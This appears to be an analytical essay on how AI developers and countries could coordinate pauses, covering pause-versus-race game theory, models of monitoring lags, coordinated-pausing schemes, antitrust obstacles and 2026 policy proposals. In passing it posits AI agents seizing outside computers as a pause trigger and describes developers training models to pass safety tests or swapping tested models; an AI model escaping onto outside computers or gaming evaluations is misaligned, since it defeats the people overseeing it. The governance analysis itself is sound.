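| **Pause** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose two developers each choose whether to pause or race. Each gets 4 if both pause, 0 if it pauses alone, 3 if it races while the other pauses, and 2 if both race. If p is the chance that the other pauses, pausing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is therefore better only when p is above 2/3. A developer that thinks the other is 60% likely to pause will race (2.6 against 2.4), even though both would be better off if both paused.

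Now suppose that racing against a paused rival is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the racer wins the rival's customers for good. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from pausing whatever p is, so both developers race and get 2 each. Game theorists call the game with the 3 a stag hunt and the game with the 5 a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose one developer promises "I pause if you pause", and the other can verify that the promise will be kept. In both games, the other developer can then no longer race against a paused rival. It has to choose between pausing together (4) and racing together (2), so it pauses. In the stag hunt, the first developer has no reason to break its promise, because racing while the other pauses would give it 3 instead of 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating would give it 5, so something must make it keep the promise, such as a contract, a law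 or an evaluator who would quickly expose cheating.

If both developers make this promise, each may wait for the other to go first, and both can keep racing without breaking their word. One of them could break the deadlock with a short pause. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over 50 weeks, and a developer pauses alone for two weeks and continues only if the other joins. If the other refuses, the developer gets 1.92 instead of 2. If the other joins, it gets 3.84. The attempt is worthwhile if the other is more than about 4% likely to join, as long as a two-week lead does no lasting damage.

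Developers could also agree on a common starting signal, as American stock exchanges do when a sharp fall in one index halts trading on all of them. If each developer has promised to pause training when a national agency confirms that AI agents have seized outside computers, none has to wait for another. This is probably the best argument for outside signals, because a developer's own test results can't start a rival's pause unless the rival hears about them and believes them.

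More developers make the problem harder. If there are five, and each is independently 90% likely to pause, the chance that all four of a developer's rivals pause is only 66%. A developer could instead promise to pause if at least three of the four do, and the chance of that is 95%, but it would then have to accept that one rival might not pause.

### Racing, pacing and the lag before anyone notices

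*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that, like real developers, can change speed at any time and react to each other. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability is at or below the safe level. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk may grow as the firm moves further past that level. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

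In this model, pacing means advancing at speed g so that capability never exceeds the safe level. If the leader is already above that level, a pause does not remove the danger immediately, because its existing models remain risky until safety research catches up.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing from the safe level exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. When the firms can see each other's progress immediately, there are three cases:

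| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

"Can last" means neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone. Below the lower cutoff, firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, even allowing for the risk. Between the cutoffs, both prefer to pace together, but a firm whose rival always races does better by racing too, as in the stag hunt.

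In one example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. If its rival keeps racing, a leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing from the start, and 0.3396 by slowing to the safe speed until the rival catches up and then racing. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

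Developers also use models internally before outsiders see them. Suppose each model stays hidden for a time L, and both firms pace until one sees that the other has cheated, after which both race forever. By then the cheater has a lead of L(1 − g). With g = 0.5 and a six-month lag, the lead equals three months of racing. If the hazard never reaches the upper cutoff and the effective hazard is at least the lower one, joint pacing can last only when:

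L ≤ L*, where B(L*) = P and P = 1/(r − g(α − β))

P is the value of pacing forever, and r is the rate at which firms discount future profits. B(L) is the value of racing against a rival that keeps pacing for a time L before it notices and starts racing too. B rises with L because a longer lag gives the cheater a longer head start, and L* is the longest lag at which cheating is not worth more than pacing. Firms cannot sustain joint pacing at any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, but they can sustain it at every lag if the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff.

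With the example's values (r = 3 and a constant hazard), the formula gives a lag L* of about 0.09 when the hazard is 0.6 and 0.61 when it is 0.9. The time unit is arbitrary, but the second lag is about seven times as long as the first. Firms that think the danger is modest therefore need to see each other's progress almost immediately.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from evaluators who work inside them and report progress before release. Such evaluators can reassure a rival only if they may publish what they learn about the company's pace, and Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish about this. Transparency also doesn't guarantee that firms will slow down, because in the model they may still all race, whatever the lag.

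The model assumes that both firms know the safe level and agree on the risk, but real developers do not. It also treats the speed of safety research as fixed, so a firm can't raise the safe level by moving staff to safety work during a pause. On the other hand, the firms in the model care only about their own profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to everyone else.

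### Why a long pause gets harder to keep

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause agreement between two countries. In the main example, the follower is six months behind the leader but needs 12 months to catch up after the leader stops, because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas and it has less to copy as the gap closes. If the follower secretly restarts, the leader has those 12 months to notice and respond.

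The time to respond shrinks even if both countries keep their word. They keep installing chips during the pause, and in the example their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore has more computing power and moves faster. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two, although the gap in capability has not changed.

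Better monitoring can make up for the lost time, at a price. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it advances secretly and gets away with it. Suppose inspectors uncover a secret project at an average rate of m per month, and the other country has w months to respond. The chance of a timely discovery is 1 − e^(−mw), and cheating does not pay when:

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)] / w = 0.383/w

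At the start, when w is 12, m must be at least 0.032. That gives a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, which makes cheating unprofitable on average, though most attempts would still succeed. After two years, m must be at least 0.067. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 times m, and cooperating adds 1.5, so neither country will accept an m above 0.056. The required m passes that limit after 18.9 months, and the agreement is then no longer worthwhile.

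| Change to the example | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | It cannot start |

Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The more informative result is that rivals with similar computing power have less time to react, which probably applies to leading developers in the same country. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement between countries with equal computing power could at least begin.

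Greater danger makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in Gan's it can make an agreement harder to enforce. When Gan assumes that a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, a country that catches its rival cheating would rather stay paused than race. The rival knows this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4.

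Growing computing power would hardly be a problem for a pause of a few weeks, like most of those in 2026. A pause of a year or more would need inspections that become faster or more frequent as it goes on.

### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme for developers with five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses training and release of that model and similar ones, and holds back related research.
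3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developers contain the dangerous model, study why it failed and add safeguards.
5. They resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that started the pause.

The trigger for pausing is an outside signal for every developer except the one whose model failed. The proposal therefore includes the promise missing from developers' frameworks, to stop when a rival builds something dangerous. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the proposal.

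| Version | How others learn of a failure | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Published results | Nobody, though the public may apply pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The developer tells them | The other developers, through contract penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | A shared auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
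| Legal requirement | A regulator tells them | The regulator | The regulator |

The voluntary version is the easiest to start, but it is also the one developers can most easily ignore. Under a contract, a developer could still break its promise and pay the penalty. Alaga and Schuett think a legal requirement should come eventually, but they consider a mutual auditor close to the best balance between what would help and what developers might accept. The main weakness of a mutual auditor is that companies may not want to give one organisation the power to cost them billions of dollars.

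Companies could also abuse the scheme. A developer might trigger a pause to catch up with its rivals, or to hold them back if it was ahead. Companies could train their models to pass the tests, or release a different model from the one the auditor tested. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so a pause meant for safety could end with a sudden jump in ability.

Alaga and Schuett don't specify which models count as "similar", though this determines which developers have to pause. If only models with the same design count, few rivals will pause. If any model of the same size counts, one company's badly run experiment could halt the whole industry.

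The events of summer 2026 looked something like the voluntary version, but by early September only Anthropic was known to have followed OpenAI in pausing training.

### Can competitors legally agree to pause?

An agreement to pause is an agreement among competitors to produce less for a while. European Union law bans agreements that restrict competition, and the US Sherman Act bans unreasonable restraints of trade. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept a good cause as a defence. The Supreme Court rejected such a defence in 1978, when an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Amodei (2026) also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

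Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer make its own commitment without discussing it with the others or urging them to pause. A pause condition tied to a danger fits that advice fairly well, because a developer that promises to stop training if a national agency confirms an escape has not made a deal with anyone.

A promise of "I pause if you pause" is legally riskier, even as a public statement. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, over an earnings call in which the company in effect offered its only competitor terms for ending a price war. The commission treated the invitation itself as the offence. So the promise that works best in the two-developer game may be the one lawyers are most likely to advise against.

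An independent auditor would reduce the antitrust risk but not remove it. Each developer could sign a separate contract and hear about failed tests from the auditor, without exchanging plans or trade secrets with a rival. But if each signs only because the auditor assures it that the others will, a court might still infer an agreement among them. In 1939 the Supreme Court found that film distributors had conspired after a cinema chain sent them all a letter that named every recipient, although there was no direct evidence of an agreement between them. An auditor would be easier to defend if it judged only safety and had no say in prices or release dates.

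A legal mandate would help most, because a company that obeys a law is not making a deal with its rivals. US antitrust law also generally protects developers who lobby together for such a mandate. Congress could instead pass a narrow antitrust exemption for safety pauses, and Alaga and Schuett note that other industries have received exemptions on matters of public importance. That exemption would not bind European regulators, however.

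*Congress moves at tech pace* reports that members of the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verifier, which would assess their safeguards and report to the Commerce Department every six months. These reports would provide regular outside evidence, but for a joint pause, a law would also have to specify when one developer's failure requires the others to pause.

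### Loosening together

Conditions that refer to rivals can also lead developers to relax their precautions together. Alaga and Schuett recall that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take.

If developers are each allowed to match the weakest safeguards among their rivals, one careless company can lead all of them to weaken their own. Suppose there are five such developers and one drops its filters against weapons advice. The other four are then allowed to drop theirs too. Anthropic's competitor-contingent commitments have a milder form of this problem.

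Standards can also slip gradually. Suppose a developer may relax a safeguard if doing so raises the total risk by no more than 10%. Once each of five developers has used this allowance, the risk is 61% higher (1.1⁵ = 1.61). If each uses it twice, the risk is 2.6 times what it was, without anyone breaking the rule. The developers could prevent this by measuring increases from the risk level on a fixed date and sharing a single 10% allowance. But someone would have to divide up the allowance, which might raise the antitrust problem again.

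A developer could at least put an end date on its own exceptions so that they don't become the new standard. For example, it might have to restore a safeguard after 90 days unless an outside reviewer found that the rival was still as careless as before.

Amodei argues that standards can also rise together, citing Anthropic's recruitment as evidence. When candidates join because of one of the company's safety practices, he asks them to tell the employers they turned down why. He says those employers become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. This is his own account, and it is more plausible for practices that are easy to adopt than for a pause that sets work back by months, since few rivals will halt training to recruit a handful of engineers.

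### What the 2026 proposals would make a slowdown depend on

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. It had 1,386 signatories by the time Fudenberg and Koh cited it in September. The employees asked for the means to slow down, such as ways to verify what others are doing, not for a pause triggered by a particular signal.

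Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing role in AI research, and the attack on Hugging Face. He writes that every frontier company should act as if the attack "had happened to them", which amounts to treating a rival's incident as an outside signal. His three-part plan doesn't turn that idea into a rule. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. These steps need not come strictly in order. Amodei says pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it, rather than halting training.

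Amodei's November essay is more specific. As quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), it proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

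Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates how much time such measures would gain. The estimates are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and the ones for waiting periods assume that developers apply a waiting period to each new improvement.

| Measure | Delay until AI automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
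| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. If the estimate is roughly right, what a developer pauses can matter more than how long it pauses, and it could keep a promise to pause a training run without slowing down much.

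Critics also question who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition can lead to a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would suit the leader best. This is a good reason to have someone other than the leader choose the signal, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

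OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Perplexity would help measure progress, but the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

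The post does not say where that limit lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reported that OpenAI had called earlier in 2026 for an international body that could slow AI development. Such a body could check compliance with the November proposal. OpenAI argues for shared rules on the grounds that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

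On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These disclosures could supply the outside signals a pause condition needs, but Burnham's outline sets no threshold at which anyone must stop.

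The AI Futures Project thinks a domestic slowdown would be too short. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years, while the American lead over China is far shorter. The project wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the US would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

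As Gan describes it, the international agreement that the project calls Plan A would require each country to declare its computing power and train models only in data centres that inspectors had audited.

| Proposal | What a slowdown would depend on | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement (July) | No stated signal; it asks for the tools first | Left open |
| Amodei (September) | Enough time to make models safe, plus agreed limits on the rate of progress | Embedded evaluators |
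| Amodei (November) | A fixed wait after each much stronger model, and a government finding of unacceptable risk | Evaluators, licensed testers and a government agency |
| OpenAI (November) | Capability relative to people, and whether people can still monitor models | Left open |
| Manchester Compact (November) | No stated threshold | Independent checks, with no body named yet |
| AI Futures Project | A treaty between the US and China | Inspectors who count chips and audit data centres |

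The AI Futures Project's opening pause resembles the two-week gamble in the two-developer game. The US would stop first and extend the pause only if China joined. The US would risk little if the pause were short compared with its lead. Raschka estimated that the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind, not counting unreleased American models. A pause of a few weeks would probably leave the US ahead if China refused, but a year-long pause might not, so the US would need a reply from China well before a year had passed.
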